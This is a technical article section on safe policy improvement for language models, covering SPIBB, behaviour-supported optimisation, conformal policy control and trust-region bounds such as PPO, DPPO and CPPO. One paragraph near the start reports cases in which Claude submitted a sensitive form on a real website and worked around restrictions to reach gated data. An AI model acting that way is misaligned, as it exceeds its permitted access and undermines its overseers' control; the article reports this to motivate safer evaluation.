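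Logged data remain useful when the label depends on a real person using the response. Developers can't observe whether a customer came back the next week, or whether a patient followed the advice, for an answer that nobody received. They can then either reweight the log or show the candidate's answers to a small share of users. Landesberg and Narayan consider reweighting workable for short outputs, for candidates that barely differ from the baseline, and for choices among a few tools. In these cases the weights are products of few factors, or of factors close to 1.

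Agents that act on live systems are the main exception to the advice to collect fresh samples from the candidate, because running the candidate can itself do harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee. The company says the real-world impact was minimal. A developer can test such an agent in a simulated copy of the system, but the certificate then applies to the real system only if the copy behaves like it. An earlier agent's log does come from the real system, but an agent's episode can run to thousands of tokens over many steps, so its importance weights will usually be even more extreme than those of a single long response.

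## Keeping the baseline's behaviour where evidence is thin

A safety test accepts or rejects all of a candidate's changes together. SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), an algorithm by Laroche and colleagues, accepts or rejects changes separately for each action in each situation. It needs no fresh samples or test set, but the same situations and actions must appear many times in its data, which almost never happens with text.

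### How SPIBB decides what to change

SPIBB takes three inputs: a log of past decisions, the baseline's action probabilities, and a threshold $N_\wedge$. Each entry in the log records a situation $x$, an action $a$, the reward, and the situation that followed. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Count how often each situation-action pair occurs in the log.
2. Mark every pair with fewer than $N_\wedge$ occurrences as uncertain.
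3. Build a model of the environment from the log, using the average reward and the observed frequency of each outcome.
4. Find the policy that performs best in this model, among the policies that give every uncertain pair the same probability as the baseline does.

Suppose the baseline chooses among four actions in some situation with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The actions appear in the log 50, 30, 15 and 5 times, and $N_\wedge = 10$. The fourth action is uncertain because it appears fewer than 10 times, so it keeps its probability of 0.05 regardless of how well it did in those five tries. The remaining 0.95 goes to whichever of the first three actions has the highest estimated value.

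The main theorem states that the resulting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{new}}$ meets the no-worse-than-baseline guarantee with a margin of

$$\zeta = \frac{4V}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|X||A|\,2^{|X|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big(\hat J(\pi_{\mathrm{new}}) - \hat J(\pi_0)\big)$$

Here $|X|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of situations and actions, $V$ is the largest possible total reward, and $\hat J$ is performance in the estimated model. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter. For a fixed $V$, the error term grows only in proportion to that number. Laroche and colleagues note that methods based on importance weights, by contrast, can need exponentially more data as episodes get longer.

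The theorem needs a very large $N_\wedge$ to be useful. The paper gives this threshold:

$$N_\wedge = \frac{8V^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|X||A|\,2^{|X|}}{\delta}$$

For a small problem with 25 situations, 4 actions, $V = 1$, $\gamma = 0.95$, $\zeta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the fraction is 320,000 and the logarithm is about 25.6, so each pair needs about 8.2 million visits. Strictly, this formula applies when every pair reaches the threshold and nothing has to be copied. If we instead solve SPIBB's own theorem for $N_\wedge$ and ignore the estimated gain, the 8 becomes 32 and each pair needs about 33 million visits.

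The experiments used thresholds of roughly 5 to 20. At $N_\wedge = 10$, the error term in this example is about 181, but no policy in the problem can score above 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The evidence that SPIBB is safe at such thresholds comes entirely from experiments.

### What happened in the experiments

In the main test, an agent has to cross a 5 × 5 grid from one corner to the opposite one. Each move goes in the chosen direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. The baseline scores 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues repeated the procedure 100,000 times with new datasets and recorded the average result and the average of the worst 1% of runs.

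Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data beat the baseline on average, but its worst runs were catastrophic, sometimes even with very large datasets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that even a long log contains them only once or twice. If a bad action turns out well by chance those few times, its estimated value is too high and the optimiser chooses it. SPIBB prevents this because it has to copy the baseline for actions with so little data. The average of SPIBB's worst 1% of runs stayed at or above the baseline, apart from slight losses when the threshold was low and the log held only ten episodes.

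A rival method, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely seen actions, did about as well on average, but only with a penalty weight of 0.003. Even then, its worst runs on small datasets fell below the baseline. At 0.002 or less it behaved like ordinary learning, and at 0.004 or more the agent ignored the goal and stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful.

SPIBB is most useful when the baseline is already good. On randomly generated problems with 50 situations and a poor baseline, ordinary learning did better than SPIBB on small datasets, both on average and in its worst runs, because most changes were improvements. With a nearly optimal baseline, only SPIBB and its variant stayed safe in the worst 1% of runs. A language model that has been through many rounds of training is probably closer to the nearly optimal baseline.

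The variant lets the new policy lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it. In the four-action example, it could take the remaining 0.05 away from the fourth action. The theorem no longer holds for this variant, but in most experiments the variant was safer and performed better than the original. This is probably because a decent baseline avoids bad actions, so the actions it rarely takes are usually worse than average. When the data came from a random policy instead, the original did slightly better.

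### Tighter bounds

The factor $2^{|X|}$ makes the required number of visits grow in proportion to the number of situations. The factor appears because any action might lead to any situation, so the proof has to bound the error in all of those probabilities at once. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of this growth by rewriting each action's outcome as a chain of yes-or-no steps: the agent either moves to situation 1 or doesn't, and if not, it either moves to situation 2 or doesn't, and so on. Every policy performs the same in the rewritten problem as in the original, but each step has only two outcomes, so the logarithm becomes $\ln(8|X|^2|A|^2/\delta)$. A second version of the bound replaces the general inequality with one based on the beta distribution, which fits two-outcome steps more closely.

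The table applies the formulas to the example above, with 4 actions and the same $V$, $\gamma$, $\zeta$ and $\delta$. The last row uses a normal approximation to the beta distribution.

| Visits needed per pair | 25 situations | 100 situations | 10,000 situations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPIBB's own theorem | 33 million | 101 million | 8.9 billion |
| Two-outcome steps | 18 million | 22 million | 34 million |
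| Two-outcome steps, beta version | 13 million | 17 million | 28 million |

This is a large reduction for big problems, but Wienhöft and colleagues call the resulting numbers infeasible in practice. In their experiments, they set SPIBB's threshold by hand, calculated the margin it implied, and found the smaller threshold that gives the same margin under the new bounds. The beta version's policy on the grid began to improve with about half as much data.

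Much of the remaining data requirement comes from the 20-step horizon and from not knowing where each action leads. A one-step decision has neither problem. Suppose a system sorts requests into 25 types and sends each request to one of 4 tools, and each result is scored from 0 to 1. This again gives 100 pairs, but by Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,700 scored examples per pair are now enough for the same $\zeta$ and $\delta$. A busy service could collect that many, so SPIBB is a realistic option for routing requests among tools or models.

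### When the baseline is unknown

SPIBB can copy the baseline only if it has the baseline's probabilities. A developer who trained the baseline has them, but they may be missing if the log comes from human experts or from a model whose interface hides them. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates them from the log by dividing the number of times an action occurs in a situation by the number of times that situation occurs.

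They prove that the guarantee survives with a larger margin and error level:

$$\hat\zeta = \zeta + \frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|X||A| + 4\ln(1/\delta')}{2N}}, \qquad \hat\delta = \delta + 2\delta'$$

where $R$ is the largest reward for one step, $N$ is the number of complete episodes, and $\delta'$ is an extra error allowance for estimating the baseline. No choice of $N_\wedge$ reduces the added term. If it could be tuned away, the authors point out, someone could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect to improve on that policy. In the 25-situation example with $R = 1$ and $\delta' = 0.025$, keeping the added term to 0.1 takes about 25 million episodes.

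They also tested the idea on a simulated helicopter, with 1,000 datasets of each size. The table shows how often SPIBB's new policy beat the true baseline.

| Baseline that SPIBB copied | 3,000 transitions | 10,000 transitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True baseline | 93% | 99% |
| Neural-network estimate | 58% | 97% |
| Estimate based on counts of similar situations | 51% | 93% |

The estimates performed considerably worse than the true baseline, which scored 2.27 on average, while the neural-network estimate scored 1.47 with the smaller datasets. SPIBB copies the estimate, including its errors, wherever data are thin, and small datasets leave data thin in much of the problem.

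Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, avoid the need for an estimate by leaving uncertain situations to whoever made the decisions before, such as a doctor. Their method recommends an action only if the logged data contain it at least $N_\wedge$ times in that situation and its estimated value is at least the baseline's average there. Otherwise it defers. The logarithm in their bound counts only the situation-action pairs that reach the threshold, however large the whole problem is. With 100 such pairs and the same $V$, $\gamma$, $\zeta$ and $\delta$ as before, the bound requires about 300,000 visits per pair, roughly a hundredth of what SPIBB's theorem requires.

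The method used a threshold of 50 on records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, and it deferred more than 95% of the time. It was the only method tested whose estimated value exceeded the doctors' own, though the estimate came from old records and no patient was treated on its recommendations. For language models, deferring would mean sending the old model every prompt on which the evidence for the new one is thin. This preserves the old behaviour exactly on those prompts but requires serving both models.

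### Why counting fails for text

If whole responses were the actions, SPIBB would change the probability of a response only if the log contained that exact response to that exact prompt at least $N_\wedge$ times. If a model gives each token of a typical 200-token response a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$, and seeing it ten times would take more than $10^{20}$ samples from the same prompt. Every prompt-response pair would therefore be uncertain, and SPIBB would return the baseline unchanged.

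Treating each token as an action helps only near the start of a response. If many users send the same prompt, the log may contain thousands of examples of each common first word, but the number of examples of any one continuation shrinks with every token. SPIBB could therefore change little beyond how the model opens its answers.

For text, the size of the bounds is a lesser problem than how evidence is counted. The next situation is always the old text plus the chosen token, so there are no unknown transitions, and the factor that causes so much trouble in the grid disappears. But a count treats two responses as unrelated even if they differ by one comma. Any substitute has to apply evidence about one response to others, so the guarantee depends on whether that generalisation is right.

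**Pseudo-counts** replace exact matches with similarity. For the helicopter, Laroche and colleagues let each logged example with the same action add between 0 and 1 to the count, depending on how close its position and velocity were. A neural-network version of SPIBB using these counts improved on the baseline's average for every threshold of 1 or more, and also improved the average of the worst 10% of runs for thresholds of 8 or more. The same network without the constraint did much worse than the baseline. The theorem doesn't cover pseudo-counts, and distance is a more natural measure of similarity for a helicopter than for text.

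**Uncertainty estimates** can also replace the strict cut-off with a budget. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, allow any change in a situation $x$ that satisfies

$$\sum_a e(x,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid x) - \pi_0(a\mid x)\big| \le \epsilon$$

where $e(x,a)$ is a bound on the estimation error for that action. Changing the probability of a well-studied action uses little of the budget $\epsilon$, and changing that of a rare one uses a lot. On the helicopter, this soft version beat the true baseline in 99% of the small-dataset runs, compared with 93% for SPIBB, according to Simão and colleagues.

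Its guarantee is harder to apply. One theorem limits the loss to $\epsilon V/(1-\gamma)$, but only for policies that are an improvement in every situation under the estimated model. Nadjahi and colleagues call this a strong constraint that leads to conservative solutions. Their more general theorem assumes that the average error at the next step is less than $1/\gamma$ times the error at the current one. Wienhöft and colleagues cite later work that found this assumption rarely holds.

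This assumption almost always fails for text. The error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of examples, and each token divides those examples among its possible continuations. The average error therefore grows at the next token by a factor of $\sum_a \sqrt{\pi_0(a)}$, summed over the possible next tokens. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the assumption requires this factor to stay below 1.05, but two equally likely next tokens already give 1.41.

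Neural networks can estimate uncertainty without counts, but many of the methods for doing so were designed to help agents explore, where overlooking an unfamiliar action only means a missed opportunity. A safe method has to detect every unfamiliar action, because the optimiser will tend to find any that the method misses. Simão and colleagues report that the exploration methods they considered were not robust enough for this purpose, and they call the lack of good uncertainty estimates the main limitation of SPIBB.

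### Staying within the reward model's data

**Support** is a cruder substitute that developers can compute for any text. A response has support if it could plausibly have come from some reference data, regardless of how many similar examples the data contains. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this test using the reward model's training data. Its method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), is meant to keep the language model's responses within the region that data covers.

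The reward model in BSPO can still predict text, so it gives both a score for the response and a probability for each next token under its own training data. In theory, a token is supported if this probability is above zero. A neural network almost never outputs exactly zero, so the experiments used a cut-off of 0.0001. Training assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens, so the policy learns to avoid them. The values of supported tokens stay the same as long as the policy uses only supported tokens.

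Support does predict reliability. The experiments used small reward models trained to imitate a larger one, which stood in for human judgment. In one run, a small model agreed with the larger one on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses and 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones. In two more runs, the gaps were 9 and 16 points. Even on supported responses, the small model in the first run disagreed with the larger one about a quarter of the time.

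BSPO also gave better final models. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o as the judge, the BSPO model beat the initial model in 58% of comparisons at step 79 of training and 62% at step 158. A model from standard training without a penalty for moving away from the initial model won 51% and 47% at the same steps.

Dai and colleagues prove that each step of their method improves performance until it reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens. Performance here means the reward model's score, so true reward could still fall. The proof also assumes exact values and an exact best response to them at every step, whereas the experiments trained neural networks on samples. The theorem has no error level and doesn't depend on the amount of data, so it isn't a statistical certificate.

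Another gap in the proof affects the comparison with the baseline. The proof replaces the penalised values with ordinary ones, which is valid only for a policy that already uses only supported tokens, and the initial model may use others. If it often uses an unsupported token that earns a high score, the first step removes that token and can lower even the measured performance. The guarantee of steady improvement therefore begins after the first step and doesn't show that the result outperforms the initial model.

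SPIBB and BSPO treat unfamiliar actions in opposite ways. Suppose the baseline gives a useful warning in Welsh, and the reward model's data contain no Welsh. SPIBB would keep the warning because there is no evidence for changing it, while BSPO would train the model to avoid it. BSPO is a reasonable way to stop a policy from exploiting a reward model's errors on unfamiliar outputs, but it doesn't preserve the baseline's behaviour in those cases.

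### Mixing the old and new policies

Conformal Policy Control, the method of Prinster and colleagues, doesn't need to see any response twice. It starts with a safe policy, whose risk is known to be acceptable, and a new policy trained in any way. It combines them by capping how much more likely the new policy can make a response:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{\min\big(\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y\mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{safe}}(y\mid x)\big)}{\psi_\beta(x)}$$

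Here $\beta$ is the cap, unrelated to the penalty weight in the training objective, and $\psi_\beta(x)$ is the normalizing constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the safe policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the new policy gives them 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. With $\beta = 2$, the minimums are 0.30, 0.18 and 0.02. They add up to 0.50, so the mixed policy has probabilities of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04. The third response is 40 times as likely under the new policy as under the safe one, but only 4 times as likely under the mixed policy. As $\beta$ falls, the mixture approaches the safe policy, and as $\beta$ rises, it approaches the new one.

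To choose $\beta$, the method uses responses from the safe policy that played no part in training, each with a measured loss $\ell_i$ between 0 and $B$. For a given $\beta$, it gives each response an importance weight $w_i = \pi_\beta(y_i \mid x_i)/\pi_{\mathrm{safe}}(y_i \mid x_i)$ and checks whether

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i \ell_i + w_{\max} B}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\max}} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the risk limit. The terms with $w_{\max}$ allow for the next, unseen response by assuming that it has the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss. The search starts with a very small $\beta$ and moves upward until the check fails, then keeps the last value that passed.

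The direction of the search matters because risk need not rise steadily with $\beta$. A large value might pass by luck after several smaller ones have failed. Picking the largest $\beta$ that looks safe would also bring back the selection problem that comes from reusing a test set. The method avoids this by stopping at the first failure and accounting for the choice of $\beta$ in the analysis.

The system can sample from the mixed policy without calculating $\psi_\beta$. It draws responses from the new policy until it accepts one, accepting each with probability $\min(1, \beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{safe}}/\pi_{\mathrm{new}})$. When $\beta$ is small, drawing from the safe policy with a similar rule is faster. The developer can change the risk limit later without retraining either model, but each answer may take several attempts.

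The cap also limits the importance weights to at most $\beta/\psi_\beta$. Suppose the two models' responses differ by a KL divergence of 5 nats and the log-weights follow the simplified normal model from the previous section. With $\beta = 10$, the system accepts about 30% of the new policy's responses, and no weight exceeds 33. If the mixed policy's estimated risk is 2% and the limit is 5%, about 1,050 calibration responses are enough to pass the check, compared with the tens of millions needed to evaluate the uncapped policy by reweighting.

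This works only when the two models overlap. At 50 nats, the same cap would accept about one response in half a million, and only mixtures very close to the safe policy would be practical.

### What the theorem covers

For a calibrated cap $\hat\beta$, Prinster and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] \le \alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

The stability term $\varepsilon$ is the expected relative change in the cap $\hat\beta$ when one data point is swapped for another. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $B = 1$, if a swap changes the cap by 2% on average, the bound is 6.9% instead of 5%. A few responses with very large weights can make the cap unstable, so a developer should check how much it changes when individual examples are replaced.

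The theorem assumes that the safe policy's true risk is at most the limit $\alpha$. Any deployed model can serve as the safe policy if $\alpha$ is high enough, but if its risk exceeds $\alpha$, the guarantee doesn't apply at any $\beta$. The developer needs to set $\alpha$ somewhat above the baseline's risk to leave room for the allowance for the next response. This slack plays the same role as the margin $\zeta$.

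Both policies must also give some probability to the same responses. The paper suggests enforcing this by mixing a small share of the safe policy into the new one. The theorem also requires exact weights. Calculating these over several rounds of updates requires too much computation, so the experiments treated all earlier policies as one mixture and estimated the largest weight from samples.

The bound limits expected loss, but the calibration doesn't check whether the new policy earns a higher reward. If training has made the policy less helpful but no more harmful, the method may allow most of that change. A developer could calibrate the mixture for harm and then run a paired safety test on its helpfulness. Alternatively, the developer could define the loss as missing reward and set $\alpha$ slightly above the baseline's average loss. This would give a no-worse-than-baseline guarantee in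 expectation, provided that the baseline's average is known.

### What the experiments tested

The paper's medical experiment used a related method from the same paper instead of policy control. This method extends conformal risk control to losses that can rise as well as fall when the setting becomes stricter. The data were answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, split into claims, each with a confidence score. The method chose a threshold and removed every claim that scored below it. Across 25 random splits of the data, the share of remaining claims that were false stayed at or below the target. The method also kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, often many more. The model that wrote the answers never changed, so the result supports filtering a model's output but not replacing the model.

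Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on active learning, where a program chooses which examples to label next. They used three datasets, covering robot-arm movements, aircraft-wing noise and healthcare use. They added an artificial rule that made some records off-limits and set the risk limit at 20%. The method kept violations at that level while the prediction error fell. In some cases the error ended up lower than without the limit, perhaps because the program wasted fewer choices on forbidden records.

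The only test of policy control on a language-model architecture used a 14-million-parameter version of Pythia, an open family of research models. The model generated sequences of 32 symbols for an artificial problem that imitates protein design, in which many sequences are infeasible. The share of infeasible sequences soon rose above 80% without control, but policy control kept it near the chosen limit while the quality of the sequences continued to improve. Limits above 60% gave slightly better results than no limit.

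A limit of 60% makes sense when a bad sequence wastes one evaluation, but an assistant that gives medical advice would need a limit of a few percent or less. Its responses would also be many times longer than 32 symbols, so a similar change per token would make the two policies differ much more, and the system would reject far more drafts.

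## Limiting the size of each training step

Policy control pulls a finished policy back towards a safe one. Developers can instead limit how far the policy moves during training. In theory, this approach guarantees monotonic improvement, meaning that no training step makes the policy worse. The developer estimates a step's gain from responses generated by the current policy, subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the step, and accepts the step if the result is positive. This can work for short episodes, but for responses of several thousand tokens the penalty is usually far larger than any possible gain.

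### How a small step can guarantee improvement

Let $\mu$ be the current policy, which wrote the responses, and $\pi$ the policy after the step. Let $R(y)$ be the reward used in training, between 0 and 1, and $J_R$ its average. If $\rho_t$ is the new probability of token $t$ divided by the old one, reweighting gives the exact gain:

$$J_R(\pi) - J_R(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(y)\Big(\prod_{t}\rho_t - 1\Big)\Big], \qquad \prod_t \rho_t - 1 = \sum_t (\rho_t - 1)\prod_{j>t}\rho_j$$

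The products make this hard to estimate for long responses. When the step is small, though, the product over the later tokens is close to 1. Setting it to exactly 1 gives a simpler estimate, the surrogate:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(y)\sum_t(\rho_t - 1)\Big]$$

The surrogate estimates the effect of each token's change as if the old policy wrote the rest of the response, so it misses the combined effect of several changes. Suppose responses have two tokens, each either "a" or "b". For each token, the old policy picks "a" half the time and the new one picks it 60% of the time. If only "aa" earns a reward of 1, the average reward rises from 0.25 to 0.36, a gain of 0.11, and the surrogate is 0.10. If the reward is 1 whenever the two tokens differ, the average falls from 0.50 to 0.48, but the surrogate is zero.

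The penalty covers this error. It depends on the total variation distance between the two policies' next-token distributions, which is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. Let $D_{\max}$ be the largest such distance after any possible prompt and partial response. For responses of up to $T$ tokens, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove that

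$$J_R(\pi) - J_R(\mu) \;\ge\; L - 2T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2$$

In the example, $T = 2$ and $D_{\max} = 0.1$, so the penalty is 0.04. Under the bound, the step is guaranteed to gain at least 0.06 with the "aa" reward and is rejected with the other reward. The factor $T(T-1)$ appears because a change at one token can interact with a change at any later token, and a response has $T(T-1)/2$ such pairs of tokens.

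A small enough step in a good direction always passes. Halving the step roughly halves the surrogate but cuts the penalty to a quarter.

Qi and colleagues trace the argument to a 2002 identity by Kakade and Langford. The identity expresses the gain in terms of the new policy's advantage (how much better its actions are than the old policy's), averaged over the situations the new policy reaches. The data contain only situations the old policy reached, so the penalty allows for the difference. Kakade and Langford's algorithm, conservative policy iteration, moves the policy only a small part of the way towards a new one at each step. In 2015, Schulman and colleagues built trust region policy optimization (TRPO) on the same idea. TRPO maximises the surrogate within a trust region, a set of policies close enough to the current one for the surrogate to be reliable.

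### Why PPO's clipping drops the guarantee

Enforcing TRPO's limit takes a lot of computation in large models. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the limit with a simple rule. Once a sampled token's ratio $\rho_t$ leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, PPO stops pushing the ratio further out. Most developers of language models use PPO or a variant such as GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

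The probability ratio of one sampled token poorly measures how far the whole distribution has moved. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio is 100, so PPO clips the update, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. When a common token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, so PPO allows the change even though 19% of the probability has moved.

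Clipping also does not keep the policy inside the range. It removes one token's contribution to the update, but all tokens share the same model weights, so updates for other tokens can push that token's ratio further out. Even if every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, $D_{\max}$ could be as large as 0.1. For a 4,000-token response, the penalty would then be about 320,000, while the reward cannot exceed 1.

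### Why long responses break the bound

Suppose a step moves at most 0.1% of the probability at any token, so $D_{\max} = 0.001$. The penalty is 0.02 for a 100-token response and 32 for a 4,000-token one. To reduce the 4,000-token penalty to 0.01, the developer would have to keep $D_{\max}$ below 0.000018.

A step that is too large cannot pass, however good its direction. With rewards between 0 and 1, changing the distribution at one token by $D$ adds at most $D$ to the surrogate, so $L$ is at most $T D_{\max}$. The penalty exceeds this bound whenever $D_{\max}$ is above $1/(2(T-1))$, which is 0.000125 at 4,000 tokens. Qi and colleagues use thresholds of 0.15 to 0.2 in their own training runs, more than a thousand times this limit.

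### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

The derivation assumes that the developer knows which policy wrote the responses. In practice, one program samples them and another calculates the updates, and the same weights give slightly different probabilities in each. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists several causes of mismatch. The programs add numbers in different orders and round them differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, a tiny rounding difference can change which ones a token goes through. The token's probability can then be 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. The sampling program may also be using weights that are several updates old.

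This mismatch can ruin a training run. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Without a trust region, the mismatch grew until performance collapsed, even with a very low learning rate. Performance also collapsed when they measured each step from probabilities recomputed by the training program, but the run stayed stable when they used the sampler's own probabilities.

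Blocking only the updates that cut a token's probability by more than 0.5 after a poor response prevented the collapse, even though these made up at most 0.5% of all updates. A looser limit of 0.8 did not prevent it.

The mismatch also affects what a guarantee covers. The bound applies to the new model $\pi$ as the training program calculates it, but users get the same weights running in serving software. A final safety test should therefore run both models in the serving software.

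### Four attempts at a repair

Trust Region Masking, the method of Li and colleagues, leaves a whole response out of the update if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. The method comes with a family of tighter bounds, which use the fact that the distance between two distributions over whole responses can't exceed 1, while the classical bound lets the accumulated change grow without limit. In the paper's example, with 4,096 tokens and a largest per-token KL divergence of 0.0001, the classical penalty is 1,677. The best new bound, which uses measurements of how much the whole responses differ, reduces the penalty to 4.1, still more than the maximum reward.

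The bounds require the KL limit to hold after every partial response the model could produce, including those never sampled. A low average doesn't ensure this. If the two policies differ greatly in one context that occurs once in a million responses, the average divergence is close to zero while the maximum is large. Li and colleagues acknowledge that masking cannot repair a violation. The bound applies only if the limit holds everywhere, and in that case the mask removes nothing. They recommend checking that the mask accepts more than 70% of responses, but strictly speaking, a single rejection shows that the condition is false.

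They also derive a bound without this condition, which subtracts the rejection rate and the distance between the two policies' whole responses. That distance is also the most the average reward can change, so the surrogate would have to exceed the largest gain the step could bring.

Masking whole responses also discards long responses more often than short ones. If one token in 10,000 breaks the limit, the mask keeps about 90% of 1,000-token responses but only 20% of 16,000-token ones. The paper proposes variants that reduce this bias by averaging the divergence over a response, but their guarantees are weaker.

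Divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), from Qi and colleagues, masks single tokens instead. It follows PPO's rule but replaces the ratio with a more direct measure of how much probability has moved. To save memory, the main version tracks only the sampled token's probability and the combined probability of all other tokens. This can miss large changes, because if the sampled token stays at 10% while 40% of the probability moves from one other token to another, the measured change is zero. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens detects most of what the main version misses, since those tokens held at least 99.4% of the probability in one run.

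*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds two rules to DPPO. The resulting method, CPPO, limits changes to early tokens more strictly, because they affect everything that follows. It also sets a budget for the average change over every partial response. Once earlier tokens have used up the budget, the mask blocks changes at later tokens that DPPO would allow. In one run, the per-token limit rose from 0.15 at the start of a response to about 0.19 at the end, and the budget was 0.015. At 8,000 tokens, these settings give a penalty of about 360,000, compared with 2.9 million for a uniform limit of 0.15.

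*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) brought many of these methods into one framework, GPPO. GPPO classifies each method by which divergence it limits and how it estimates that divergence. PPO, for example, limits a one-sample estimate of total variation. The paper's theorem extends the classical bound to KL, chi-squared and other divergences, but it doesn't help with long sequences. Its penalty grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so it is infinite when rewards are undiscounted, as is usual with language models.

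### The bounds on one example

The table compares the bounds for a very small step. Suppose that responses have 4,000 tokens, and that the step changes the distribution at every tenth token by 0.001, with a KL divergence of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ at each changed token. This is the smallest KL divergence possible for a change of this size, which favours the bounds that use KL. $\bar D_t$ is the average change at position $t$, $K_{\max}$ is the largest per-token KL divergence, and $b = 0.0001$ is the budget for the average change. For GPPO, $\gamma = 1 - 1/T$, which gives an effective length of 4,000 tokens.

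| Bound | Penalty | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classical | $2T(T-1)D_{\max}^2$ | 32 |
| Trust Region Masking | $4\sum_t \bar D_t \min\big(1,\,(T-t)D_{\max},\,\sqrt{(T-t)K_{\max}/2}\big)$ | 0.07 |
| DPPO, using the average change | $4\sum_t \bar D_t$ | 1.6 |
| CPPO, with a uniform limit | $2T(T-1)D_{\max}\,b$ | 3.2 |
| GPPO, using KL | $2\gamma K_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ | 64 |

The KL divergence over a whole response is 400 times $2 \times 10^{-6}$, or 0.0008. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the two policies' responses is then at most $\sqrt{0.0008/2} = 0.02$. The average of any reward between 0 and 1 can therefore change by at most 0.02. The smallest penalty in the table is more than three times the largest gain the step could bring.

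DPPO's average-change bound cannot guarantee an improvement, however small the step, because the surrogate is at most $\sum_t \bar D_t$ and the bound subtracts four times that sum. As Qi and colleagues say, this penalty is smaller than the classical one for long responses. But a simpler argument gives a better guarantee. The average reward cannot fall by more than the distance between the two policies' responses, which is at most $\sum_t \bar D_t$.

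This simpler argument gives a no-worse guarantee with a margin, here $\zeta = 0.02$. It requires no reward data and holds for any score between 0 and 1, including a true reward that nobody can measure. However, it allows only a very small change to the model. A KL divergence of 5 nats per response, as in the earlier examples, is more than 6,000 times the limit for this margin.

### What happens in training

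Most of these methods are good at keeping training stable. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. PPO clipping, however, made training less stable than using no clipping. Trust Region Masking kept it stable with a KL threshold of either 0.05 on each response's largest divergence or 0.001 on its average. Looser thresholds of 0.1 on the largest and 0.002 on the average worked only when used together.

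The threshold of 0.05 is 500 times the value in the paper's worked example. At 4,096 tokens, this threshold alone gives a penalty of about 2,600, so the theory doesn't explain why these runs improved.

Mao and colleagues compared the methods on four Qwen3 models. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on three years of AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students.

| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B-Base | 8B-Base | 30B-A3B-Base |
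| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| Trust Region Masking, largest divergence | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Trust Region Masking, average divergence | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

CPPO scored highest on every model, and its lead over DPPO was largest on the 30-billion-parameter model, which also had the longest responses. Position seems to matter, because assigning the same set of limits to tokens at random worked less well. But each method's score comes from its best checkpoint, chosen on these same 90 problems, so all the scores are somewhat too high, and differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

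Methods with stronger guarantees didn't always score higher. On the 30-billion-parameter model, masking on the largest divergence scored far below GRPO, even though it is the method closest to the theory and GRPO's clipping has no valid bound.

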